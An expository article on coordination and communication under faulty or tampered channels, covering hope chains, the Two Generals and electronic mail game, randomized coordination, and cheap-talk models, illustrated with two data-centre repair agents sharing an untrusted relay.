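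The logicians replace it with a weaker notion called *belief*. An agent believes a fact if it knows that the fact holds *provided that the agent itself is correct*. Unlike the beliefs calculated above, this kind has no degrees. Whatever B believes in this sense is true if B is correct. A faulty B may have false beliefs, but it might launch or hold regardless of its instructions, so the designer loses nothing by using belief as the trigger.

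Belief accounts for B's doubts about itself, and the logicians add an operator called *hope* to account for B's doubts about A. An agent hopes for a fact if, supposing the agent is correct, it believes that fact. The table gives the three definitions for a fact φ.

| Notion | Definition for agent i | Example from the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, K | φ holds in every situation that fits i's records | B knows that its log contains "go" |
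| Belief, B | i knows that if i is correct, then φ | B believes that "go" really arrived |
| Hope, H | If i is correct, then i believes φ | All that B can conclude about A's plan from a "go" sent directly by A |

Kuznets argues that hope captures exactly what a message from a possibly faulty sender conveys. If A is correct, it sent "go" because it believes it will launch. If A is faulty, it might have sent "go" for any reason or none, so B learns nothing about A's plan. B can therefore conclude only that if A is correct, then A believes it will launch, which is the definition of hope.

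Under the hope operator, a faulty agent counts as hoping for everything, even a contradiction, and "hope" here does not mean a feeling or a forecast. *Self-Correcting Gossip Protocols* (2026) explains that a faulty agent hopes for everything because the models link it to no possible situations, which makes any statement about all its possible situations trivially true.

The hope operator treats a faulty sender's messages as worthless, which discards information if B knows how the sender misbehaves. Kuznets proposes a more general operator, *creed*, for senders of several known types. His example is a puzzle about an island of knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. One islander says of himself and another, "At least one of us is a knave." A knave could not say this, because it would be true, so the speaker is a knight and the other islander is a knave. A listener who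 knows a speaker is a knave can also learn from him by reversing what he says, as B could with a channel that nearly always flips.

### Why f + 1 separate chains are enough

B can conclude even less from a message that A sends through a relay. B knows only that the relay, if correct, believes that A, if correct, believes it will launch. If any agent along the way is faulty, the whole message is worthless.

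Schlögl and Schmid (2023), in *A Sufficient Condition for Gaining Belief in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems*, call such a sequence of senders a *hope chain*. They prove that if at most f agents can be faulty, a receiver can believe a fact once it has arrived through f + 1 chains that have no agent in common. Each faulty agent can spoil only one of these chains, so at least one is made up entirely of correct agents, and the fact it carried is true even if the receiver doesn't know which chain that is.

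This is why two matching copies were enough when A was reliable and the tamperer controlled only one of three relays. If the tamperer might control two, B needs all three copies to match.

The theorem has conditions that are easy to overlook:

- The fact must stay true once it is true. "A has decided to launch" qualifies if the agents treat a plan as final once sent. "A still intends to launch" does not, because A may have changed its mind since.
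- A correct agent must send the message only if it believes the fact. If A is programmed to say "go" as encouragement, extra copies won't help.
- The chains must share no agent at all, including the one at the start. If A itself may be faulty, copies of its message through a hundred relays still amount to a single chain. B would need reports from other agents that had observed the fact for themselves.

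A designer also has to count the relays as agents. *Network Abstractions for Characterizing Communication Requirements in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* (Rincon Galeana and Schmid, 2023) uses a model in which each link joins two particular processes, so a faulty process cannot impersonate another. But a compromised relay can put A's name on any message. If the designer treats the relay as part of the link, B may mistake its forgeries for reports from several independent agents.

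Kuznets and colleagues give an example in which simply counting reports goes wrong. Two investigators each send a report to headquarters through three aides, and up to two of these eight people may be compromised. Headquarters receives four matching reports and two false ones. The rule seems to require only f + 1 = 3 matching reports, but these four come from only two investigators, and both might be compromised. There are at most two disjoint chains, so the theorem does not apply.

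Headquarters might still work out the answer. Kuznets and colleagues point out that the protocol could require aides to behave differently if their investigator sent a false report. The aides' actual behaviour might then rule out that both investigators were compromised. So f + 1 disjoint chains are enough for belief, but not always necessary.

Identifying a faulty agent also reduces the number of chains needed. If f is 2 and B believes that a particular relay is faulty, B can ignore every chain through that relay and accept a fact that arrives through two other chains. Schlögl and Schmid give a procedure for building the list of faulty agents. It starts with any agent that has sent a message no correct agent could send, such as an account of its history that contradicts an earlier one. It also includes any agent that directly reports being faulty, because that report is true whether or not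 the agent is correct. The procedure then adds agents that enough disjoint chains have reported as faulty, and repeats this step until the list stops growing.

The theorem doesn't involve probabilities, but choosing f usually requires them. Suppose there are three relays, an intruder compromises each one independently on 10% of nights, and the designer sets f at 1. Two or more relays are then compromised on 2.8% of nights, when the theorem offers no protection. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues note that systems of this kind can typically guarantee nothing once more than f agents are faulty. This is one reason engineers of critical systems also try to detect and repair faulty agents instead of relying only on the correct ones to outnumber them.

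### Acting without certainty

Belief in the logicians' sense is still a demanding standard, because the fact must hold in every situation that the limit f allows, however unlikely. A designer who can accept one failed repair in a hundred may reasonably think B needs less assurance than this. Courts also accept less. Zamir and Moses cite the criminal standard of guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which can be read as a very high probability, and the lower "balance of probabilities" in British civil cases.

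Zamir and Moses show that graded belief can be enough and work out how strong it has to be. In their example, Alice and Bob want to fire at the same moment, but each message between them has a 10% chance of getting lost. When Alice wants to fire, she sends Bob two messages and then fires whatever happens. Bob fires if he receives at least one of them. He also sends Alice a "yes" or "no" beforehand to tell her whether he will fire. Bob must fire at least 95% of the times that Alice does. He does so 99% of the time, since both of Alice's messages get lost only once in a hundred.

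Alice's belief that Bob will fire depends on what she hears back.

| What Alice hears | How often | Her belief that Bob will fire |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 89.1% | 1 |
| Nothing | 10% | 0.99 |
| "No" | 0.9% | 0 |

Alice therefore sometimes fires when she is certain that Bob won't, and the pair still meet their target comfortably. (She would do better to hold after a "no", which would raise the success rate to about 99.9%. Zamir and Moses chose the rule for analysis and don't recommend it.)

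Her average belief when she fires is 0.891 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.99, which is also the success rate. Zamir and Moses prove that the two are always equal if any randomness in the agent's decision to act is unrelated to the condition that must hold for the action to succeed. A high success rate therefore requires strong belief most of the times the agent acts. If an action succeeds with probability 1 − ε², the agent's belief must be at least 1 − ε in at least a fraction 1 − ε of the cases where it acts. For a success rate of 99%, the agent must have a belief of at least 0.9 in at least 90% of those cases.

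This answers the objection when the probabilities are known, as they are for random message loss. Tampering is harder to handle because the result applies to one fixed adversary at a time. Suppose an intruder discards both of Alice's messages and then Bob's "no". Alice hears nothing. If she assumes that messages are only lost at random, she still puts the chance that Bob will fire at 0.99, when it is actually zero.

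## Deciding whether to act when messages may not arrive

Once an agent has estimated how likely the others are to act, the payoffs determine whether it should act too. In El Mir and colleagues' four-player Stag Hunt, Stag is worth choosing when the chance that all three others will join is above 0.3. If the three choose independently, each must join with a probability of about 0.67, because 0.67 cubed is 0.3. In a group of ten with the same payoffs, each of the nine others would have to join with a probability of 0.87.

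The repair needs only two agents, but A should launch only if it believes the probability that B will launch is above 7/8. Suppose for now that nobody tampers with the relay, which loses each message by accident with probability e. As before, A announces its launch and goes ahead, and B launches only if the message arrives. Only A risks launching alone. It believes B will launch with probability 1 − e, so the plan is worthwhile for A as long as e is below 1/8. If the relay loses 10% of messages, A launches alone on 10% of the nights when it wants the repair.

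A could avoid launching alone by waiting for B to confirm. But then B would launch alone whenever the relay lost the confirmation.

### The coordinated attack problem

In the *coordinated attack problem*, also called the Two Generals problem, two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy and will win only if they attack together. They communicate by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger. Jim Gray described the problem in 1978, although Aspnes's *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) traces it to a 1975 paper that used a different name for it.

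The generals want a plan under which neither ever attacks alone. They also have no standing order to attack, so if no messages get through, both stay in camp. De Jaegher (2007), in *Efficient Communication in the Electronic Mail Game*, credits the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses with a 1984 result on this problem. Their argument that no such plan can ever lead to an attack works backwards from the last message:

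1. Suppose the plan leads both generals to attack after some number of messages have arrived.
2. Whoever sent the last message doesn't know whether it arrived, and so attacks either way.
3. Since nobody ever attacks alone, the other general must also attack either way. The last message was therefore unnecessary.
4. The same reasoning removes the message before it, and so on, until the generals attack without any messages. This contradicts the starting assumption.

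The argument can also be stated in terms of knowledge. If the plan rules out attacking alone, a general who attacks knows that the other is attacking too, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. The attack therefore requires this endless chain, which is called common knowledge. Each message that arrives adds at most one level to the chain, so no finite number of messages is enough.

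The result still allows for common knowledge that doesn't depend on messages. If both data centres have reliable clocks and a standing order to launch the repair at two o'clock on the first Sunday of the month, they have nothing to confirm. However, they can't safely cancel it through the relay, because a cancellation raises the same problem as an invitation.

The result also concerns certainty. If the company is willing to accept an occasional failed repair, the question is whether a long exchange of confirmations can make the agents confident enough to act.

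### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that two agents may fail to act together even if messages almost always arrive. The version below takes its numbers from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* and replaces the two players with the data centres. Both agents should launch on the 49% of nights when there is a fault and hold on the other 51%. Only A can see whether there is a fault.

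| | Both hold | Both launch | One launches alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No fault (0.51)** | 2 each | 0 each | −4 for that agent, 0 for the other |
| **Fault (0.49)** | 0 each | 2 each | −4 for that agent, 0 for the other |

If there is a fault, A's machine automatically sends a message. B's machine confirms it, A's machine confirms the confirmation, and so on. The relay loses each message with probability e, and the exchange stops at the first loss. Each agent then sees only how many messages its own machine sent.

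Suppose A's machine sent five messages. Either the relay lost A's fifth message, or that message arrived and the relay lost B's reply. The first possibility has a relative weight of e. The second has a weight of (1 − e)e, because A's message had to get through before the relay could lose the reply. The probability that the relay lost A's own last message is therefore

> e / [e + (1 − e)e] = 1 / (2 − e)

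This is always more than one half, and it is 0.53 when e is 0.1. The calculation is the same for A and B, and for any number of messages above zero.

The rest of the argument is an induction on the number of messages, starting from the assumption that A holds when there is no fault:

1. *B's machine has sent nothing.* Either there is no fault (0.51), or there is one and the relay lost A's first message (0.49e). The first is much more likely, and A then holds. B should hold too.
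2. *A's machine has sent one message.* A knows that there is a fault, but the chance that B received nothing, and is therefore holding, is more than one half. Even if B would launch after receiving the message, A's expected payoff from launching is below ½ × (−4) + ½ × 2 = −1. Holding pays 0, so A holds.
3. *B's machine has sent one message.* B knows that there is a fault and that A knows it. But the relay has probably lost B's confirmation, which means that A's machine has sent only one message and A is holding. B holds.
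4. *Any higher number.* The agent thinks it more likely than not that the other is one step behind, and the previous step shows that an agent one step behind holds. So it holds too.

The agents therefore never launch. If the relay loses one message in a thousand, their machines exchange about 1,000 messages on an average night with a fault, and both agents still hold. Their average payoff is 1.02, all of it from nights without a fault. If the relay never lost a message, they could earn 2. The payoff stays at 1.02 for any e above zero, however small.

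The induction depends on the payoffs. When the exchange stops, each agent assigns probability (1 − e)/(2 − e) to the other not being one step behind, which is just under one half for small e. An agent needs that probability to be 2/3 to launch in this game and 7/8 in the repair, so the agents hold in both. If the threshold were 0.3, A could launch after sending one message, and the induction would stop at its second step.

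Automatic confirmations give A extra information, but in this case they make coordination harder. Under the earlier plan, with a single message and no confirmations, A assigned a probability of 0.9 to B launching. With automatic confirmations, that probability falls to 0.47 if none arrives, because A expects a reply and takes silence as evidence that B did not receive the message. A is therefore reluctant to launch, which gives B a reason to hold even if B has received the message.

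### Which assumptions the result needs

Economists have mostly responded to this result by relaxing one of its assumptions. In 1989, Monderer and Samet relaxed the requirement of certainty. A fact is *common p-belief* if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone believes it, and so on. If p is high enough given the payoffs, the agents can coordinate much as they would with common knowledge.

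Judged by the common p-belief it creates, one fairly reliable message can be more useful than many levels of confirmation. If agents use a single message with a 10% loss rate, a message that arrives creates common 0.9-belief in the fault, because B is certain of the fault and A is 90% sure that B knows. This is enough for the repair. With unlimited automatic confirmations, the agents can reach common p-belief only for p up to 0.47, however many messages arrive, because the agent whose last message went unconfirmed always thinks it was probably lost.

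In *Faulty Communication*, Morris (2002) finds that coordination still fails when messages have more realistic timing and when groups of more than two players hold public meetings that never bring everyone together. But Morris concludes only that the result "may be robust" to letting players decide whether to communicate.

*The E-Mail Game Revisited* (Dulleck, 2002) drops the assumption that each player can distinguish every message count. Suppose B's display shows the same reading for any count from three to seven. If A launches only when its own machine has sent at least four messages, this reading leaves B with ten possible situations, and A holds in only one of them. With a 1% loss rate, the chance of that situation is about 0.10, which is below the 1/8 risk that B can accept in the repair, so B launches. A can then launch whenever its count is four or more, since B's count must be at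 least three. If the shared reading covered only four counts, the risk would be 0.13 and B would hold.

A single blind spot therefore stops the induction at every higher count, including counts that both agents can read exactly. The remedy works only if A knows about the blind spot and B's unclear reading excludes zero. If the reading includes zero, B can't rule out a night without a fault. Dulleck believes that people's inductive reasoning is rough in a similar way, but doesn't present these limitations as especially realistic. Software can count exactly, so a designer would have to add the roughness deliberately.

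The induction also assumes that each agent expects the other to follow it to the end. Suppose A thinks there is a 90% chance that B launches after receiving any message. Once A receives a confirmation, it knows that B received a message, and a 90% chance that B launches is enough for A to launch too. This exception is unreliable because it depends on A's doubts about how B reasons, and two agents that run on the same model have less reason for such doubts.

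The remaining assumption is that the machines keep confirming automatically. De Jaegher reports that Binmore and Samuelson (2001) instead let players choose whether to send messages and pay attention to them, both of which slightly reduce their payoffs. Players can then settle on a plan with a fixed last message. The sender of that message doesn't expect a reply, so it learns nothing from silence and its belief stays at 1 − e.

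The table shows plans of this kind applied to the repair on a night when A wants to launch and the message loss rate is 10%. Each agent launches only if it has received every message it should receive under the plan.

| Messages in the plan | Both launch | One launches alone | Neither launches | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% (A) | 0% | 8.10 | 8.90 |
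| 2 | 81% | 9% (B) | 10% | 8.71 | 7.99 |
| 3 | 73% | 8% (A) | 19% | 7.89 | 8.54 |
| 10 | 35% | 4% (B) | 61% | 7.74 | 7.43 |

Longer plans lead to fewer lone launches only because they lead to fewer launches overall. When at least one agent launches, the chance that only one does is 10%, regardless of the plan's length. Each extra message adds another chance of failure and shifts the risk of launching alone to the other agent. A does best with one message and one confirmation, and B does best with a single message.

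Agents could still get stuck with the ten-message plan, because each has a reason to wait for ten messages if it expects the other to. De Jaegher rules out most of these plans by dropping one more assumption, that a confirmation proves receipt. An agent can now say "OK" without having received anything. Plans with five or more messages then depend on an empty threat: an agent that catches a false "OK" must hold, yet still use resources to send the next reply so that the other doesn't realise it has been caught. Plans with three or four messages fail because an agent that gets an unexpected "OK" should launch. A sender that planned to hold would gain nothing by using resources to send it, so the sender probably means to launch. Only plans with one message, or one message and one confirmation, pass both tests.

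This reasoning works if the relay can only lose messages, as de Jaegher assumes. If an intruder can forge them, an unexpected "OK" may have come from the intruder, so B should not take it as a sign that A means to launch.

### When the tamperer chooses which message to drop

So far, the relay has lost messages at random. Even a tamperer that can only drop messages is much more dangerous, because it can choose which ones to drop. In any plan from the table, it can let through every message except the last, so that the agent that sent it launches alone every time instead of 10% of the time.

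A less predictable sequence of messages doesn't solve the problem if the agents' rule is fixed and the tamperer knows it. Aspnes's *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* shows why with a list of possible nights. On the first, both agents want the repair and every message arrives. Each later night has one more message missing, until none arrive. Between any two neighbouring nights, at least one agent sees no difference and so must do the same thing on both. If the two agents always acted alike, they would have to make the same choice every night. But they start the repair on the first night and hold off on the last, so on some night in between, one must start the repair while the other holds off. The tamperer only has to find that night and drop the same messages.

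Even a small chance of such a tamperer can affect A's decision. Suppose A uses the one-message plan and assigns probability s to the tamperer dropping its message tonight. A's belief that B will launch is then (1 − s)(1 − e), where e is the rate of accidental loss. If e is 10%, this belief stays above the 7/8 A needs to launch only if s is below 2.8%. If the relay never loses messages by accident, A can tolerate s up to 12.5%. Above the applicable limit, A should hold every night, even when nobody touches the relay, so the possibility of tampering is enough to prevent coordination although both agents are honest and neither has misjudged the risk.

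### What randomising can achieve

The agents can do better if the tamperer can't predict which message matters. Varghese and Lynch proposed a way to do this in the 1990s. Both agents send a message in every round for a fixed number of rounds, r. The tamperer can drop any messages it likes, but it can't read them or see the agents' random choices. The rule, as Aspnes's notes describe it, works like this for two agents:

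1. Each agent keeps an *information level*, which starts at 0. Every message includes everything its sender knows, including its level.
2. When an agent learns that the other has reached level k, it raises its own level to k + 1 if it isn't already there.
3. Before the first round, A secretly picks a random whole number from 1 to r, called the *key*, and includes it in its messages.
4. After the last round, an agent launches only if it knows the key, knows that both agents want the repair, and has a level at least as high as the key.

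If every message arrives, both agents reach level r and launch. If the tamperer interferes, the agents' levels may differ by at most one. Suppose there are ten rounds and both agents want the repair. The tamperer lets every message through for four rounds, lets only A's message through in the fifth, and then blocks all messages. A finishes at level 4 and B at level 5.

| Key | A (level 4) | B (level 5) |
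|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Launches | Launches |
| 5 | Holds | Launches |
| 6 to 10 | Holds | Holds |

The agents act differently only if the key is 5, which has a probability of one in ten. The tamperer could have stopped the messages at a different point, but it would still have had to guess the key. The chance of disagreement is therefore at most 1/r.

*An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* shows that information levels match levels of knowledge exactly. An agent at level 1 knows what both agents want. At level 2, it also knows that both of them know this, and so on. In the electronic mail game, there was no number of levels at which the agents could safely start launching. Varghese and Lynch's rule picks the number at random and hides it from the tamperer.

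Varghese and Lynch proved that, for any rule, some pattern of dropped messages makes the chance of disagreement at least 1/(r + 1). The 2026 analysis raises this bound to 1/r, which the rule above achieves. Both bounds assume that neither agent may launch if either wants to hold, and that both must launch if both want to and every message arrives.

To see where 1/r comes from, let ε be the largest chance of disagreement the company will accept. On any night, the two agents' probabilities of launching can then differ by at most ε.

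- An agent at level 0 hasn't learned that the other wants to launch, so it must hold. Its probability of launching is 0.
- An agent at level 1 can't rule out that the other is still at level 0 and certain to hold. Its own probability of launching can therefore be at most ε.
- An agent at level 2 can't rule out that the other is at level 1, so its probability can be at most 2ε. Each further level adds at most another ε.
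- If every message arrives, the agents reach level r after r rounds and must launch with probability 1. So rε must be at least 1, and ε at least 1/r.

By the same reasoning, a company that accepts only a 1% chance of disagreement needs 100 rounds. If the tamperer cuts the connection when the agents have reached level 5, each may launch with a probability of at most 5%. A rule that makes lone launches rare therefore also makes it easy for the tamperer to prevent the repair.

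Accidental message loss is far easier to handle than tampering. *Coordination Through Stochastic Channels* (Fraigniaud, Patt-Shamir and Rajsbaum, 2025) studies agents whose messages each arrive with a fixed probability. For two agents and a loss rate e of at most one half, the lowest possible chance of disagreement after r rounds is e^r. The table compares this with the bound for a tamperer.

| Rounds | Random loss of 10% | Tamperer chooses what to drop |
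|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | 1% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 33% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

The two columns use slightly different rules about which decisions are allowed. In the random-loss model, for example, an agent that wants to launch and hears nothing may still launch. This doesn't change the main lesson that a loss rate measured on nights without tampering is almost no help in predicting how a group will cope with a tamperer.

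Varghese and Lynch's rule also has two weaknesses in the data centres. First, the threat model for the repair lets the intruder read messages, and an intruder that reads the key can stop the exchange at the level that makes the agents disagree every time. The agents must therefore encrypt the key from end to end. Second, an agent whose level equals the key may suspect that the other is one level lower and holding, which gives it a reason to hold too. The same worry stopped everyone from launching in the electronic mail game. The rule therefore suits agents that follow their instructions despite this suspicion, and a company that runs both agents can require this more easily than two companies with one agent each.

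### What a designer can change

Changing the *payoffs* is probably the best first step, because dropping messages can't affect them. Launching alone currently has a payoff of 0, as the database stays offline all night. Suppose the engineers make the repair program check for its partner and stop after a few minutes if it finds none, which raises that payoff to 6.5. An agent then needs only a 1/3 chance that the other will launch, instead of 7/8, to justify launching. This is low enough to stop the induction in the electronic mail game even with a 10% loss rate. If a tamperer causes an agent to launch alone, that agent is now only half a point worse off than if both had held. The check must not rely on the same relay as the messages, or the tamperer could make every repair stop.

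A later deadline allows more rounds. If a round takes one second, 1,000 rounds take about 17 minutes and reduce the chance of disagreement to 0.1%. If messages were only lost at random, three rounds would achieve the same. The deadline must stay fixed, because the tamperer could drop any message that postpones it.

Limiting the tamperer can matter more than adding rounds. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* also considers a network that delivers at least one of the two agents' messages in every round. The lower bound then falls by a factor of three with each round, rather than only as 1/r. No rule can beat this bound, but Varghese and Lynch's rule may no longer be the best one in this setting.

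The number of confirmations should usually be zero or one. The agent that sends the last message risks launching alone, so it should be the one that would lose less by doing so. If messages are lost by accident, repeating the first message is better than confirming it. With a 10% loss rate, sending three copies reduces the chance that B receives nothing to 0.1%, and A doesn't have to wait for a reply. Repetition doesn't help against a tamperer that can drop all three copies.

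A *public channel* removes much of the doubt about what others have heard. *Consensus with Stochastic Broadcast* (Fraigniaud, Patt-Shamir and Rajsbaum, 2026) studies broadcasts that reach either everyone or no one. An agent that receives a broadcast knows that all the other receivers have it too, and only the sender is unsure whether it got through. If the sender also knew, agreement would be trivial. The sender would know on a shared notice board where agents can read their own posts, or on a conference call.

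Broadcasts help even when they are unreliable. In the four-player Stag Hunt, suppose the three other players choose Stag only if they hear from the first, and each message has a 60% chance of arriving. If the first player sends separate messages, all three arrive only 22% of the time, which is below the 30% needed to make Stag worth choosing. A single broadcast reaches all three players 60% of the time, which is above that threshold.

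The channel has to actually be public. If the compromised relay hosts the notice board, it can show A one version and B another, and each agent will wrongly assume that the other sees the same one. Morris's result also suggests that a series of smaller meetings can't replace one that everyone attends. For the repair, the telephone line between the two centres' engineers is better because the intruder can't interfere with it and each side can hear the other answer.

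## Judging whether possible tampering makes agents lie

So far both agents have been honest, even when neither could trust the relay. A may have a reason to lie if its goals differ from B's. Possible tampering could strengthen that reason by letting A blame the relay for a false message, or weaken it if B's doubts leave A with less to gain from exaggerating.

Suppose the two data centres share a pool of spare machines. Each evening A reports its load, and B decides how much of the pool to lend. Both want A to have enough, but A would like a little more than its load justifies, which gives it a motive to overstate its load.

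### How much a biased sender can say

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed this kind of conflict in the Crawford–Sobel model. The sender knows a fact and sends a free message that nobody can verify, and then the receiver acts. In the standard example, A's load is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. B wants to lend a share equal to the load, while A wants B to lend the load plus b, where b measures A's bias. Each agent's loss is the square of the distance between the share B lends and the share that agent wanted.

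B can't assume A's report is accurate. If b is 0.1 and B lends whatever A reports, A will report a load of 0.5 as 0.6. If B starts subtracting 0.1, A will report 0.7 instead. Exact reports therefore can't be an equilibrium.

Vague reports can keep A honest because they don't let it exaggerate slightly, and a large exaggeration would get it too much. Suppose A wants 0.1 more than its load. It says "low" when its load is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise, and B lends the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. With a load of 0.2, A wants 0.3. Saying "low" leaves it 0.15 short, but "high" would give it 0.35 too much, so it tells the truth. At a load of exactly 0.3, A wants 0.4, which is equally far from both offers.

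In an equilibrium of this kind, each range must be 4b longer than the one below it, which limits how many ranges fit between 0 and 1. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest possible number as −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up.

| A's bias b | Most ranges A can distinguish |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.04 | 4 |
| 0.08 | 3 |
| 0.12 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 |

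With a single range, B learns nothing from the message. The numbers in the table are upper limits, because the agents can always end up in the babbling equilibrium, where B ignores A's message.

### When random errors reduce exaggeration

*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) adds an unreliable channel to this model. The message is a number from 0 to 1. With probability ε, the receiver gets a random number instead of the one sent, and it can't tell which it got.

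Errors can give A a reason to misstate its load even when it has no bias. Suppose ε is 0.1 and A reports a load of 0.8. If B reads reports literally but allows for errors, it lends 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77. A would have to report 0.83 to get the 0.8 that both agents want. With a load of 0.2, it would have to report 0.17. Blume and colleagues show that two agents with the same interests can avoid this by agreeing on a small set of messages that a random error would almost never produce. B can then treat any message from the set as genuine.

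Errors can help when the sender is biased. Blume and colleagues give an example where b is 0.1 and ε is 1/126, or about 0.8%. The agents reserve two numbers for the higher ranges, and A uses all the others for the lowest.

| A's load | What A sends | What B lends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.04 | Any other number, chosen at random | 0.10 |
| 0.04 to 0.32 | The first reserved number | 0.18 |
| 0.32 to 1 | The second reserved number | 0.66 |

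If B receives a number that isn't reserved, there is a 5/6 chance that A's load is in the lowest range and a 1/6 chance that an error produced the number. B therefore lends 5/6 × 0.02 + 1/6 × 0.5 = 0.10.

Without errors, B would lend only 0.02 when A reports the lowest range. If A has a load of 0.04, it wants 0.14, so it would claim to be in the middle range and get 0.18. The errors raise the lowest offer to 0.10, which is just as close to 0.14 as 0.18 is, so A no longer gains by exaggerating. A can now distinguish three ranges instead of the two that a perfect channel would allow.

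B's average loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300. The finer ranges alone would reduce it by 0.0028, but 0.0004 is added back because some messages are tampered with, and another 0.0015 because B can't tell which ones. A's average loss falls by the same amount as B's, since in equilibrium it is always B's plus b².

This is an improvement of less than 3%, and 1/126 is the best error rate for a bias of 0.1. Blume and colleagues cite a proof that no mediator could reduce B's loss below 0.0300 either. With this code, their formulas give a break-even error rate of about 2.5%. Above that rate, as with a relay that garbles one message in ten, the agents would do better with a perfect channel.

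Errors matter more when the conflict is large. If the bias b is between 1/4 and 1/2, a perfect channel carries no information, but a channel with any error rate above zero can carry some. At certain smaller biases, such as 1/8 and 1/18, errors can't help.

The errors in the model increase how much B learns, but strictly speaking, the model doesn't address lying. Blume and colleagues note that its messages have no meaning apart from how the sender uses them, so the idea of deception doesn't apply.

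The benefit also depends on the errors being random. B trusts the two reserved numbers because a random draw would almost never produce them, but a tamperer that knows the code can send the second number every night and make B lend 0.66. In an extension, the chance of an error may depend on what A sends, but the false message is still random.

### When someone may secretly replace the report

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies deliberate interference. A sender announces how an institution will report on some fact. The report follows that announcement with a known probability, called the institution's *credibility*. Otherwise, the sender secretly replaces the report with whatever message suits the sender best. The receiver sees the message but doesn't know whether the sender replaced it.

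In their example, a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible and asks the central bank to report on the economy. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The table shows the firm's profit.

| Investment | Good economy | Bad economy |
|---|---|---|
| Large (2) | 1 | −1 |
| Small (1) | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| None (0) | 0 | 0 |

The firm makes a large investment if it believes the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4. It invests nothing if that probability is below 1/4, and makes a small investment if it is in between.

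If the bank is fully credible, the leader's best choice is a report that is right three times in four. The firm then makes a large investment after a "good" report and still makes a small one after a "bad" report. It invests 1.5 on average, but its average profit is 0.25, the same as it would earn with no report.

Now suppose the leader secretly replaces one report in three, always with "good". If the bank's genuine "good" reports were right only three times in four, seeing "good" would no longer justify a large investment. The leader therefore does best by having the bank always report truthfully. The firm then sees "good" two-thirds of the time, and it is true in three-quarters of those cases, which is just enough to justify a large investment. After "bad", the firm invests nothing and avoids a loss. Its average profit rises to 0.33.

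| Credibility | Genuine report | Average investment | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Right three times in four | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 75% | Never calls a bad economy good | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 70% | Sometimes reveals that the economy is bad | 1.4 | 0.30 |
| 66.7% | Fully accurate | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 65% | Tells the firm nothing | 1 | 0.25 |

The last two rows show what Lipnowski and colleagues call a *collapse of trust*. At 65%, the firm's belief after "good" would be only 0.74 even if every genuine report were accurate, so the leader can no longer obtain a large investment and does best by revealing nothing. A drop in credibility of less than two percentage points leaves both sides worse off.

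Lower credibility can help the receiver when a fully credible sender would have withheld useful information. In the example, a "bad" report from the fully credible bank leaves the firm with a 1/4 chance that the economy is good, so the firm still makes a small investment. As credibility falls, the leader has to let the bank reveal more bad news to keep "good" reports believable. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that, apart from some special cases involving ties, when a sender has this kind of motive there is always some prior belief at which some drop in credibility helps the receiver.

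In some cases, no level of mistrust makes B better off. Suppose A always wants B to launch, and B can only launch or hold. B starts with an even chance that the launch would succeed and needs a belief of at least 7/8 to launch. If A's side replaces up to one report in seven with "go", it can keep the genuine reports just accurate enough to bring B to 7/8. At that belief, launching and holding are equally good for B, so the reports don't benefit it. If A's side replaces more than one in seven, B holds every night and again gains nothing from the reports.

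In every version of the model except one, trust can collapse for some prior belief and some credibility level. The exception is the version where a receiver that knew the truth would always do what the sender likes best. Collapses are rare near full credibility, where they happen only if the receiver must completely rule out some possibility before it will take the sender's favourite action. A designer should therefore worry less about credibility falling from 100% to 99% than about the level at which trust collapses.

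All these results describe the sender's preferred equilibrium and assume that the sender can commit to a reporting method in advance. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) finds that a sender that cannot commit can often do equally well if it gathers evidence privately and discloses it in a form the receiver can verify.

With no commitment and no verification, the predictions can be fragile. B will usually have some evidence of its own, such as its logs. In *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk*, Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky (2023) prove that even very weak private evidence can make the sender's best equilibrium unattainable when there are only two possible states of the world and the sender wants the same action in both. That equilibrium survives only if it involves no communication or sometimes reveals one of the states for certain. In one of their examples,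 the sender's payoff falls from 3 to 2 however weak the evidence is. Small changes in what the sender wants matter less. In *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives*, Steg, Garashli and colleagues (2024) show that such changes eliminate some equilibria but the sender can still obtain its highest payoff.

### Blaming the relay night after night

When the same agents meet every night, B can punish A for a false report, but A can blame the relay. Economists call this *imperfect monitoring*, meaning that the players see evidence that depends on what the others did but doesn't prove it.

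*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studied the problem in cartels. When the market price falls, the members can't tell whether one of them has secretly sold too much or demand is weak. To deter cheating, they have to respond to a low price with a price war, even though the cause may have been weak demand.

The same thing happens with the spare machines. Suppose an accurate log lets B check each morning whether the load reported to it the night before was right. On 10% of nights, the relay replaces A's report with a random number. A gains 1 point when a lie arrives intact, and nothing on average when the relay sends a random number instead. B can punish A by suspending the sharing, but then each agent loses 2 points a night.

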